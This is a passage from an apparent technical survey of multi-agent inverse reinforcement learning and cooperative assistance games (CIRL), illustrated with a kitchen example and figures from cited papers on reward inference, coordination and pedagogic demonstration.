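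Freihaut and Ramponi rely on the randomness to leave only one equilibrium, but this requires a lot of randomness. If both hunters had β = 5, the game would have one equilibrium in which they nearly always hunt stag and another in which they nearly always hunt hare.

A more basic limit is that the observer can generally recover only an agent's *average* reward for each action, taken over what the others do. If Ben chooses A 90% of the time, Cara can learn 0.9·R(A, A) + 0.1·R(A, B) for Ana, up to a constant, but she can't separate the two parts. Freihaut and Ramponi do recover the full reward, up to a constant, for zero-sum games in which it splits into one term for each player's action. Few shared tasks have rewards that split this way. For example, the value of lifting one end of a pot depends on whether somebody has the other end. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) presents a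 method that returns a set of plausible rewards when the observed equilibrium gives too few independent equations.

### Choosing a policy in order to learn

Cara can learn more if she takes Ben's place as Ana's partner. Ana knows the shared reward, but Cara doesn't. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) study this arrangement in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*. In each episode, Cara commits to a policy, Ana sees it and responds, and Cara observes the response.

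Suppose Cara commits to B five times, and Ana answers with B each time. Under the A-only reward, Ana would be indifferent, and if she broke ties by tossing a coin, she would choose B all five times with probability 1/32. The jackpot reward therefore looks much more likely. But Ana would also answer with B if (B, B) were worth only 0.5, in which case (A, A) would still be the better plan.

To find out how much (B, B) is worth to Ana, Cara can commit to choosing A with probability *q* and B otherwise. Ana then expects *q* from choosing A and (1 − *q*)·*x* from choosing B, where *x* is the value of (B, B). With *x* = 10, Ana switches from B to A once *q* passes 10/11, or about 0.91. With *x* = 0.5, she switches at one third. By varying *q* and watching for the switch, Cara can work out *x* from Ana's choices between gambles, which she could not do from Ana's choices between certain outcomes.

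Kleine Büning and colleagues prove a general result of this kind under two conditions:

- The partner always responds optimally.
- The learner can create any dynamics for the partner. For every possible rule that gives the probability of the next state after each of the partner's actions, the learner has a policy that produces it.

At least one policy then has a best response that identifies the reward up to a *positive affine transformation*, which means multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant. (Constant rewards also fit, as they always do.) All the transformed rewards have the same best joint policy, so the learner doesn't need to know more.

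The result is weaker than it may sound, because the policy that reveals the reward depends on what the true reward is. The learner can test a guess in a single episode, but the theorem doesn't provide one. It also assumes that the learner sees the partner's complete policy, including what the partner would do in situations that never came up. Few learners have nearly as much control over their partner's surroundings as the theorem requires.

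For learners with less influence, Kleine Büning and colleagues offer an algorithm. After each episode, the reward *r* must satisfy

(P_{π₁,π₂} − P_{π₁,b}) (I − γP_{π₁,π₂})⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action *b* of the partner.

Here π₁ is the learner's policy, π₂ is the partner's response, and each P is a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The product (I − γP)⁻¹ *r* lists the value of every state. The constraints require the partner's response to lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action would lead to. They are linear in *r*, so a linear program can find a reward that satisfies them. The learner picks one such reward at random, commits to the best policy for it, observes the response and adds the new constraints.

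The average loss compared with the best possible policy goes to zero if two conditions hold. Whenever a guessed reward leads to a poor joint policy, some truly optimal response by the partner must look like a mistake under that guess, and the partner must break ties at random. Cara's game doesn't meet the first condition. If she guesses that (A, A) is best and commits to A, Ana's best response is A under either reward, so it doesn't look like a mistake. The algorithm always plays what is best under its current guess, and in this game that is never the mixture that would show which reward is correct.

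Kleine Büning and colleagues mainly tested their algorithm in a 7×7 maze where two agents move a cart toward three rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3. The partner knows where the rewards are and steers. The learner doesn't know where they are, but it chooses exactly two doors to unlock at each step. After a few episodes, the algorithm lost much less reward than a standard method that used only the partner's response to one random door policy. When the partner was Boltzmann-rational and the learner saw only the partner's moves, observing the same maze more times still helped, but observing new mazes helped considerably more. These results are averages over 5 and 10 simulated runs, and the partner always knew the learner's policy in advance. A person working with a robot would usually have to guess the robot's policy from its actions, a case the researchers leave to future work.

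Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, quantify the benefit of changing policy. They study one-shot games in which a leader commits to a policy and a Boltzmann-rational follower responds. The follower's reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features. If the follower has five actions, its responses to one leader policy reveal at most four independent ratios between the action probabilities, which can't determine more than four weights. They prove that in some games a leader that uses only one policy loses reward because of this ambiguity, no matter which policy it picks or how many responses it observes.

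Their own algorithm chooses policies that are informative about the most uncertain weights. With d features, the leader's loss after *K* rounds is at most of order d/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. No method can do better than order √(d/K) on the hardest games, so halving the loss takes four times as many rounds. The two bounds still differ by a factor of √d.

### Learning a partner's reward while pursuing one's own

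Kleine Büning and colleagues assume that both agents have the same reward function. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. The learner observes its own reward, which may have any relation to its partner's, and solves two nested optimization problems.

In the inner problem, the learner plays against the partner, records what happens, and adjusts its estimate of the partner's reward to make the recorded moves as probable as possible. To do this, it compares the features that the current estimate predicts with those that occurred. If the partner reaches the pot more often than predicted, the learner raises the weight on reaching the pot. In the outer problem, the learner changes the reward function it uses to plan its own behaviour, so that the resulting pair of policies earns the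 learner more of its real reward. It estimates the direction of improvement by nudging all the parameters at once in a random direction and then in the opposite one, which takes much less computation than testing each parameter separately.

The main StarCraft II test has two allied units fighting one stronger enemy. Because the game hides the enemy's state and actions, Mao and colleagues made one ally the "expert", which knows the true reward, and the other the learner. With the new method, policies based on the learned rewards earned 18.87, compared with 19.01 when both agents knew the true reward. The older interactive method, which assumes a shared reward, earned 18.94, and an inverse reinforcement learning method using fixed demonstrations earned 17.56. So interaction helped, but the new method had no advantage over the older interactive one, and was unlikely to have one here because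 the two allies did share a reward.

The new method's advantage appeared when the agents' rewards differed. In a simulation of a robot finding its way around a person, the method scored −21.09 for the robot, close to the −20.22 that agents reached when they knew both rewards. Assuming a shared reward lowered the score to −54.20.

Both results measure how well the policies perform, but a reward estimate can produce good policies in one task without being correct. Mao and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of the outer problem shrinks at a rate of 1/√K over *K* rounds, but this convergence doesn't guarantee that the method finds the true reward. Each round also requires training new policies for both players, which would be slow for a robot working with a new partner.

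### Partners that are still learning

Equilibrium methods need partners that have finished learning. Partners that are still improving can be more informative, because each change in their behaviour gives evidence of the reward they are trying to increase. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) describes the basic problem, in which an observer sees a sequence of policies and looks for the reward function that explains each update.

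Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi (2023), in *Multi-Agent Learning from Learners*, extend a single-agent method that Jacq and colleagues published in 2019. They assume that each agent learns by *soft policy iteration*. The agent works out the value Q(s, a) of each action under everyone's current policies, then gives each action a new probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). The number α acts like 1/β in the Boltzmann formula. If π is the old policy and π_new the new one, then

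R(s, a) = α ln π_new(a | s) + αγ·E[KL(π(· | s′) ‖ π_new(· | s′))],

up to reward shaping. The new probability of an action reveals its value under the old policies. The second term takes out the part of that value that comes from later steps. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the policy changed in the next state. With several agents, R is again an average over what the others do.

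Suppose Cara had arrived while Ana and Ben were still settling into their habit. Each chooses A 95% of the time, and α = 0.1. Under the jackpot reward, A is worth 0.95 to Ana on average and B is worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. After one update she chooses A 98.9% of the time. Under the A-only reward, B is worth nothing and she chooses A 99.99% of the time. If Cara sees 98.9%, she can calculate that A is worth 0.1 × ln(0.989/0.011) ≈ 0.45 more than B. If she already knows that (A, A) is worth 1 and a mismatch 0, then (B, B) must be worth (0.95 − 0.45)/0.05 = 10. A few updates later, Ana and Ben would almost never choose B, and most of this evidence would be gone.

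The formula depends only on how an agent updates, so it works even if the agent's new policy is worse than its old one, which can happen when everyone updates at once. Caliskan and colleagues also show that if the recovered reward predicts the logarithm of every new action probability to within δ, it is within αδ(1 + γ) of the true reward, again on average over the other agents' actions and up to shaping.

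The experiments are much more modest than the theory. Two agents moved around a 3×3 grid, each trying to reach the far corner. In one version, both also tried to keep away from each other. In a second version, one tried to stay close while the other tried to get away. After 10 updates, the recovered rewards had average correlations of 0.54 and 0.44 with the true ones. Rewards recovered in one version also had correlations of 0.32 to 0.40 with the true rewards of the other version, so the goal that both versions share may explain much of the agreement. The method also requires knowing α and the learning rule, which is reasonable for programs from the same designer but hardly for a person.

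### Shared features and separate preferences

Agents in the same environment often care about the same things to different degrees. Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*, use this to learn from many agents at once. Their method, ΨΦ-learning, writes the reward of agent *k* as

R_k(s, a) = Φ(s, a) · w_k.

Φ is a list of features common to all the agents, such as whether an agent has just served soup, served salad or bumped into another agent. The *preference vector* w_k contains agent *k*'s weight for each feature.

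For each agent, the method also learns *successor features* Ψ_k, the discounted total of each feature to expect after an action if the agent then follows its usual policy. The value of an action is therefore

Q_k(s, a) = Ψ_k(s, a) · w_k.

Suppose Ana is ten steps from serving soup, with a discount factor of 0.9, and will probably bump into someone on the way. Her successor features might be 0.35 for soup, 0 for salad and 0.2 for bumps. If her weights are 20, 15 and −1, her current plan is worth 0.35 × 20 − 0.2 = 6.8. If Ben gives soup a weight of 5 but shares her other weights, the same plan is worth 1.55 to him. He can calculate this without planning the route again.

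The learner starts with records of what other agents did, labelled by agent but with no rewards or goals. It adjusts each agent's Ψ_k and w_k until they make that agent's recorded actions probable under the Boltzmann formula. It then recovers the shared features from

Φ(s, a) ≈ Ψ_k(s, a) − γΨ_k(s′, a′),

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Ordinary methods for successor features start from known Φ and calculate Ψ, so Filos and colleagues call this step *inverse temporal difference learning*. The learner also requires the same Φ to explain the rewards it receives itself. When choosing an action, it looks through the successor features of every agent it has observed, as well as its own, and takes the action with the highest value under its own preferences. In effect it borrows another agent's plan whenever that plan suits its own goal.

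Filos and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) · [φ_max · min_j ‖w′ − w_j‖ + error terms],

where w′ is the learner's preference vector, w_j is that of an agent it has observed, and φ_max limits the size of the features. The error terms depend on how accurately it has learned the features and successor features. The closer its preferences are to those of some agent it has watched, the better it should do from the start. With γ = 0.9 the multiplier is 20, so the guarantee is loose unless one of them wants nearly the same thing.

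To test the inferred rewards, Filos and colleagues trained new agents on them and scored the results on a scale where training on the true rewards gives 1. On a simulated roundabout the new agents scored 0.92, ahead of 0.85 for the best imitation method. On a grid with coloured coins they scored 0.77 against 0.73. In FruitBot, a more complex game that agents play from screen images, they scored only 0.35, about the same as copying the demonstrations, which scored 0.37. Each figure is an average of three runs.

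The learner's own experience also improved its model of others. On the roundabout, ΨΦ-learning predicted about 95% of the other drivers' actions in recordings it hadn't trained on. Simple copying and ΨΦ-learning without experience of its own each predicted a little over 80%. By acting in the environment, the learner apparently learned features that also mattered to the other drivers.

The method leaves the ambiguity that comes with several agents. Filos and colleagues prove that the features it learns explain the demonstrations, but only up to reward shaping. It also treats each agent as solving its own problem, with the other agents as part of the environment. After watching Ana and Ben choose (A, A) for a month, it would still have learned nothing about (B, B).

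The method is most useful when a new goal combines things that different agents have already shown they want. In one test on the coin grid, some demonstrators collected only red coins and others only green. The learner then had to collect both colours, collect one while avoiding the other, or avoid both. It reached the best possible performance after one episode, while the imitation method it was compared with took 100.

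## Assistance games, in which only one player knows the shared reward

An observer like Cara usually has to learn from behaviour that isn't intended to teach her. But in an assistance game, the player who knows the reward earns more of it when the other player understands it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined this game in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) and called its players the human and the robot. Here, Ana is the human and Ben is the robot.

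| Part | Symbol | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| World states | S | where the cooks are, what they carry, what is in the pot |
| Human's actions | A^H | Ana's moves |
| Robot's actions | A^R | Ben's moves |
| Transitions | T | the probability of each next state, given the state and both moves |
| Reward parameters | Θ | the possible recipes, soup and salad |
| Reward | R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) | 20 points for serving the dish that θ stands for |
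| Prior | P₀(s, θ) | the probability of each starting state and recipe |
| Discount factor | γ | how much less later rewards count |

The game starts with a state and a recipe θ drawn at random from a prior that both players know. Only Ana sees θ, and it never changes. At each step, both players see the state, choose their moves, receive the same reward R, and see what the other did. A solution is a pair of policies that maximises the expected discounted sum of R, averaged over the recipes that could have been drawn.

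Because both players' rewards depend on Ana's θ, Ben makes coffee for her instead of wanting it for himself, as the robot in the earlier example did. If he learns that she prefers tea, his belief about θ changes but his objective doesn't. Economists study a similar problem in which an employer designs incentives for an employee with desires of his own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a robot need not have any, so Ana and Ben differ only in that Ben doesn't know θ. This assumes that engineers can build a robot that pursues Ana's reward.

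The shared reward also gives Ana a reason to make herself understood. Suppose that if she goes straight to work, Ben guesses the recipe correctly half the time. They serve the dish after 8 steps if he is right and after 14 if he is wrong. With γ = 0.9, this is worth about 6.6 points on average. If she first uses one step to reveal the recipe, they always serve after 9 steps, which is worth about 7.7. No separate reward for teaching is needed, because the discounted value of R already reflects both the time the extra step takes and the time it saves on average.

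### A human who is part of the environment

An earlier model leaves this incentive out. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes a *hidden-goal MDP*, in which an assistant sees the whole state and everything the person does, but not the person's goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a decision problem for one agent that can see the whole state.) The person and the assistant take turns, and the assistant tries to maximise the person's total reward.

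So far this is close to an assistance game. The main difference is that the model takes the person's policy π as an input. This policy gives the probability of each action for a given state and goal. It has no memory and need not be good. The assistant can therefore treat the person as part of the environment, as Ben did with Ana in the simplest version of the kitchen.

In this model, Ana would never compare 6.6 with 7.7. She follows π whether or not Ben understands her, and π can't depend on what he already believes. A designer could add a revealing first step to π by hand, but solving the model would not show whether that step was worth taking.

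The designer also needs a way to obtain π. Fern and colleagues use the person's behaviour to estimate both π and how often the person chooses each goal. To get useful estimates early on, they start with a prior that favours policies close to optimal.

Even with π known, finding the assistant's best policy can be very hard. Fern and colleagues prove that it is as hard as solving a general POMDP with a short horizon, even when the outcome of every action is certain. However, the proof relies on unusual cases in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

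They also study an easier version in which the assistant can only offer help with the person's next action. The person accepts an offer that suits the goal, which earns a bonus, and ignores any other offer without penalty. Offering help with the most likely action works well here. Suppose each goal leads to one definite action in each state. Each time Ben's offer is wrong, Ana's actual move rules out goals that had at least half of the remaining probability. With 16 equally likely goals, he can therefore be wrong at most four times before he knows the goal.

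### Turning two players into one planner

When Ana's policy isn't fixed in advance, the best policy for each player depends on the other's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues deal with this by imagining a *coordinator* who chooses both policies before Ana learns θ. The idea comes from *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012). In that paper, the coordinator sees only what every player sees and gives each player a rule for turning private information into an action.

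They illustrate the saving with two controllers that each see one shared bit and one private bit, then choose between two actions. Each controller has 16 possible strategies, so there are 256 pairs to compare. A coordinator who has seen the shared bit needs to consider only 4 rules for each controller, or 16 pairs. Doing this for both values of the shared bit takes 32 comparisons.

In an assistance game, Ana's θ is the only private information. At each step the coordinator gives Ben an action and gives Ana a rule, such as "go to the pot if the recipe is soup and to the board if it is salad". It then sees what Ana does and updates its belief about θ. This is a POMDP with a single decision-maker. Its hidden state is the world state together with θ, so it has |S|·|Θ| hidden states, as many as when Ben treated Ana as part of the environment.

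Ben's belief about θ is also all he needs to remember. The current state contains everything else that affects the future, so past moves matter only as evidence about the recipe. Ana saw the same moves and knows the prior, so she can work out his belief. There is always an optimal pair of policies in which Ben uses only the state and his belief, and Ana uses the state, Ben's belief and θ.

General team problems lack this structure. If each cook had a private camera, Ben would have to consider what Ana might have seen and what she thought he had seen. With two possible images per step, each cook would have one of 1,024 private histories after ten steps, and the coordinator would need a rule covering all of them. Researchers call such a problem a decentralised POMDP. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that with two or more agents and a finite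 horizon, these problems are NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve all of them in time that grows only polynomially with their size.

### Planning without listing every rule

The reduction keeps the number of hidden states small, but the coordinator's choices grow exponentially with the number of recipes. A rule for Ana must specify a move for every recipe, so there are |A^H|^|Θ| rules, and the coordinator chooses one of them along with one of Ben's actions. If Ana and Ben have five moves each, the coordinator has 5² × 5 = 125 choices per step with two recipes and about 49 million with ten.

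Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid listing the rules. Planning algorithms for POMDPs work backwards from the end of the game using a Bellman update, which calculates the value of a plan now from the values of the plans that could follow it. A plan σ for Ben consists of an action a^R and a follow-up plan σ(a^H) for each move Ana might make. Once σ is fixed, Ana knows how he will respond to each of her moves. Her best move for soup therefore doesn't depend on what she would have done for salad, and the algorithm can find it separately:

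V_σ(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ · max over a^H of Σ T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) · V_σ(a^H)(s′, θ).

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. Malik and colleagues write the reward as depending only on the state and θ. With ten recipes and five moves, the algorithm now tries five moves per recipe instead of considering 5¹⁰ rules, and it still finds an optimal pair.

The same approach works for a human who makes mistakes. If Ana is Boltzmann-rational, the algorithm replaces the maximum with an average over her moves, weighted by how likely she is to make each one. Those probabilities still depend on how Ben will respond.

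Malik and colleagues measured the speed-up in a cooking game in which each player prepares one ingredient or nothing at each step. The pair scores 1 for making the right recipe. With two ingredients, exact planning took these times:

| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
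| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster. It reduces the computation at each planning step by a factor of only 3³ = 27, so much of the speedup presumably comes from these savings multiplying over several steps. Adding a third ingredient slowed both methods. The modified update took five seconds, and the standard one hadn't finished after two hours.

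For larger games, they built the update into an approximate search. With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 samples, the search scored 0.63 on average, compared with 0.43 without the update. One game they solved had about 10¹⁰ states. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) still consider this kind of planning too slow for a robot to do while it works with someone. Assistants for much larger sets of goals rely on learned approximations.

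### A shared prior and a fixed, known recipe

The coordinator's solution assumes, among other things, that both players know the same prior, which might not be true in a real kitchen. Suppose Ana thinks Ben starts with even odds on soup and salad, when in fact he gives soup only a 10% chance. She takes one step toward the pot. With the numbers used earlier, that step multiplies the odds on soup by about 7.4, so she expects his belief in soup to be 0.88. It is actually 0.45, so he still goes for the lettuce. Ana would have taken a second step if she had known. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that the common prior lets either player calculate the robot's belief.

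The model also assumes that Ana knows θ. If she had to taste the soup to find out whether she wanted it, each taste would give her more private information. The hidden state would then have to include what she had learned so far, and the count of |S|·|Θ| would no longer hold. The true recipe must also be in Θ, since Ben can't come to believe in a recipe he gives zero probability.

A third assumption is that θ stays the same. After Ana takes five steps toward the pot, Ben's odds on soup are about 22,000 to 1. If she then changes her mind, she has to take five steps toward the board to bring him back to even odds. Because Ben treats θ as fixed, the longer he has watched her, the slower he is to notice a change.

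Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, drop this third assumption. In their game, the human sees a new θ in each round and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both see the reward. The θ values can follow any sequence that doesn't depend on earlier play. The aim is to do nearly as well as the best fixed pair of policies for the whole sequence.

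Finding the best pair of policies is hard even for a central planner. With ten possible values of θ and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs. The planner can simplify the search by treating the assistant's policy as a menu that lists one response for each human action. For each θ, the human picks the best entry. Adding an entry helps less when the menu already has good ones, and fast algorithms for problems with such diminishing returns guarantee an average reward that approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair earns. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless two classes of problem that most computer scientists believe are different turn out to be the same.

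### When the two halves come from different solutions

The assumption that the players have settled on the same pair of policies may be the hardest to satisfy. Suppose Ana can pick up a red plate or a blue plate before she starts, without a penalty. She could use red for soup and blue for salad, or the reverse. If Ben interprets the plates the same way, they always make the right dish. The table shows the average reward, ignoring discounting, if the recipes are equally likely and a wrong dish earns nothing.

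| | Ben takes red to mean soup | Ben takes red to mean salad | Ben ignores the plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana uses red for soup | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Ana uses red for salad | 0 | 20 | 10 |

The game has two optimal pairs, and a planning algorithm could return either one. If Ana follows her half of one pair and Ben follows his half of the other, they make the wrong dish every time, and Ben would do better by ignoring her. The coordinator avoids this problem because it chooses both halves together. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming both players to follow one plan is infeasible when one is a person, and leave the coordination problem to future work.

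Ben can't infer the recipe from Ana's actions without assuming a policy for her. To update his belief when she picks up the red plate, he needs to know how likely she was to do this if the recipe was soup and how likely if it was salad. An optimal pair of policies provides these probabilities for an Ana who follows her policy in that pair. If the real Ana picks up plates at random, Ben should learn nothing from her choice, but he will conclude that he knows the recipe. If she takes an action that has zero probability under the assumed policy for every recipe, he can't use Bayes' rule to update his belief.

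Malik and colleagues tested how the simulated human's policy affects success in a task with four recipes and three ingredients. When the human took the robot's learning into account, the pair made the right recipe more than 90% of the time, even if she was only Boltzmann-rational. When she acted as if working alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was fully rational and about 40% if she wasn't.

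If Ben can't tell which kind of human Ana is, he has to choose which mistake to risk. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) contains a proof that it is safer to assume she isn't trying to teach. The reasoning takes two steps:

1. When Ana really isn't teaching, a Ben who assumes so is giving his best response. A Ben who looks for hidden lessons can't do better.
2. When Ana is teaching, she chooses what works best with a Ben who assumes she isn't. They therefore earn at least as much as he would with an Ana who wasn't teaching.

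The pair therefore never does worse when the learner wrongly assumes that the player who knows the reward isn't teaching than when it wrongly assumes that she is. This compares only the two mismatches, so a pair who both expect teaching may still do best.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac suggest how two players can arrive at the same pair without an agreement. Both start from what the human would do if she worked alone. The robot works out how to respond to that, the human works out how to respond to the robot, and the robot then interprets her actions accordingly. They compare the starting point to a *focal point*, an obvious choice such as meeting at noon. They prove that this single round of reasoning is enough to reach an optimal pair if it produces different human actions for every goal and those actions don't reduce the reward.

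In the plate example, the method would work if the red plate were slightly nearer the pot and the blue one nearer the chopping board. Working alone, Ana would then take red for soup and blue for salad, so both players would start with the same association. If the plates were equally convenient for both recipes, the starting point would favour neither convention and the method would have no signal to use.

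A more direct approach is to find out what policy the person actually follows. If that policy is fixed, finding the robot's best response is again a single-agent POMDP, much like Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal model. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues call this an *assistance POMDP* in *AssistanceZero* (2025). The robot's performance then depends on how well the designer has modelled the person. In their house-building game, models that treated people as roughly optimal reward-maximisers predicted real players' actions poorly. After three minutes, these models had built about 80% of a house, while real players had built 25%.

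The robot could also infer the person's policy along with the reward. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), an assistant gives advice to an agent that is free to ignore it. The assistant knows neither the agent's reward parameters nor its biases, so it has to plan for many combinations of the two. Planning this way protects the assistant against a wrong guess about the agent only if the biases it considers include one close to the agent's own.

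When the same pair plays many times, they can learn to coordinate from the results. In the plate example, if the players could see the score, Ben could tell after one round which convention Ana was using. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give a general method for their repeated game. After each round, the human works out what a central planner would have both players do, then follows her half of that plan. The assistant never sees the plan and adapts to her using only actions and rewards. Whenever she changes her policy, the assistant has to learn what her actions now mean, so she should change it rarely and the assistant should adapt quickly.

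With this method, the total shortfall from the 63% benchmark grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4) over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the players already share a code linking sequences of human actions to assistant policies, the shortfall grows only as √T. For 10,000 rounds, these terms are 1,000 and 100, before constants that depend on the number of actions. The assistant can use any of a broad class of learning algorithms, but the guarantee holds only if the human follows her own algorithm exactly.

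## Teaching and interpreting objectives through actions

In an assistance game, each of the person's actions advances the task and gives the robot evidence about what she wants. The action that advances the task most may be poor evidence. Classic inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) ignores this conflict because it assumes what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an expert demonstrator, someone who acts as if she were alone. They prove that in some games she would get more reward by acting differently, even when the robot assumes she is an expert demonstrator.

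### Paperclips and staples

In one example game, a human and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human knows θ, while the robot starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely. The human moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends.

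An expert makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. A robot that assumes it is watching an expert does best by acting on the average of the θ values consistent with what it saw. After two staples, θ could be anything from 0 to 0.5, so the average is 0.25. Making 90 staples is then worth 67.5 and making 50 of each is worth 50, so the robot makes staples. After one of each, the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, because 90 of either item would be worth only 45.

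Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, worth 1.02, the robot adds 90 more, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, worth 1, the robot adds 50 of each, for a total of 51. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own move but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

The human should make one paperclip and one staple whenever θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and 51/92 (about 0.554). Starting with two staples leads to 92 staples in all, worth 92(1 − θ), while starting with one of each leads to a total that is worth 51 whatever θ is. These values are equal when 92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives the lower limit of θ = 41/92. By symmetry, the upper limit, beyond which starting with two paperclips is better, is 51/92.

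The robot has no reason to change its responses when she does this. If she makes one of each, the average value of θ is still 0.5. If she makes two staples, θ must now be below 41/92, which makes staples an even better choice for the robot. She also makes one of each in nearly every case where the robot should make 50 of each, since a robot that knew θ would do so only when θ was between 4/9 and 5/9.

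However, teaching raises the average total across all values of θ only from 69 to about 69.3. The theorem shows that expert demonstrations can be a mistake, but the size of the loss depends on how often the human's ordinary action would mislead the robot.

### Choosing a more informative route

The same conflict appears in longer tasks. In a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, then the robot starts again from a random square and steers itself. The reward depends on how close the robot is to several known points, but only the human knows how much each point is worth. An expert steers the robot straight to the best place and keeps it there. The robot learns where that place is but not much else, so it may drive past other good places later.

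The robot uses maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that looks for a reward function whose typical paths would collect the same features, in total, as the path it saw. To teach such a robot, the researchers' algorithm picks the path τ that maximises

φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) lists the feature totals along the path, θ contains the true weights, and φ_θ lists the totals the robot would expect from someone with those weights. The first term is the reward for the path itself. The second is a penalty, scaled by η, for the difference between the path's totals and the expected ones.

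Suppose each step near the pot is worth 1 and each step near the chopping board is worth 0.8. Nine steps by the pot earn 9, while five by the pot and four by the board earn 8.2. If the robot expects someone with these preferences to take six steps by the pot and four by the board, the squared differences from those counts sum to 25 for the first path and 1 for the second. Subtracting η = 0.1 times these sums from the rewards gives scores of 6.5 and 8.1, so the human should visit both places.

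Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn sets of weights, with 3 features and again with 10. The instructive paths did better on all three measures: the reward the robot lost through its mistakes, the error in its estimated rewards, and the error in the behaviour those estimates predicted. Each difference was far larger than chance would explain (F > 962). However, the human was also simulated, and her algorithm was designed around how this robot learned.

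The benefit of teaching also depended on how rational the robot assumed the human to be. If it assumed that she moved at random, it learned nothing from her path. If it assumed that she was almost perfectly rational, it expected the same path under many different rewards, so she couldn't show it which one was correct. The robot lost the least reward when it assumed a level of rationality between these extremes.

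### What people do when they are showing

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted that experienced users would teach instead of giving expert demonstrations. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, tested whether people change their behaviour when they want somebody to learn from it. In their model, the observer assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task and uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward function R from a path j. A demonstrator who is showing the task chooses the path with

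P(j | R) ∝ P_observer(R | j)^α.

The better a path identifies the true reward, the likelier she is to take it. A larger α makes her more selective.

For example, Ana can reach the pot by two equally short routes, one of which passes the chopping board. When she wants soup, she takes each route 40% of the time. When she wants salad, she ends up at the pot by mistake, 10% of the time by the route past the board and 2% by the other. If Ben initially thinks soup and salad are equally likely, seeing her take the route past the board raises his belief in soup to 0.80, and seeing her take the other raises it to 0.95. To show him that she wants soup, she would favour the route that avoids the board by about 1.2 to 1 if α = 1, and by 5.7 to 1 if α = 10.

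In the first experiment, 60 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the correct goal. The others earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. Reaching the goal was enough to identify it, but the second group still took the more revealing path more often, averaging 1.82 of every three trials to the first group's 1.05. They also swerved more on the way to a corner goal, which the model hadn't predicted. Ho and colleagues suggest that these participants were trying to signal a direct move toward the corner.

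The second experiment, with another 60 people, used orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points, giving eight possible reward functions. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing it made detours over the safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them. The people showing the task revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the other group. Both groups earned about the same number of points because extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty, so the experiment didn't measure how much reward people would give up to teach.

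An ordinary IRL algorithm recovered the true rewards more accurately from the showing demonstrations, even though it assumed that everyone was simply doing the task. A learner can therefore benefit from teaching even if its algorithm doesn't account for it. There is less evidence about whether people teach while working alongside a robot. Malik and colleagues found encouraging signs of teaching in a pilot study they describe as very preliminary.

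### Interpreting an action as a lesson

Ben could learn still more by taking into account that Ana is trying to inform him. A *pedagogic* actor chooses actions partly for what they will convey. A *pragmatic* observer interprets actions by assuming that the actor is pedagogic, whereas a *literal* observer assumes that the actor is only doing the task. The term "pragmatic" comes from the study of language. If Ana tells Ben that some of the onions are chopped, he will normally infer that some aren't, because otherwise she would have said "all".

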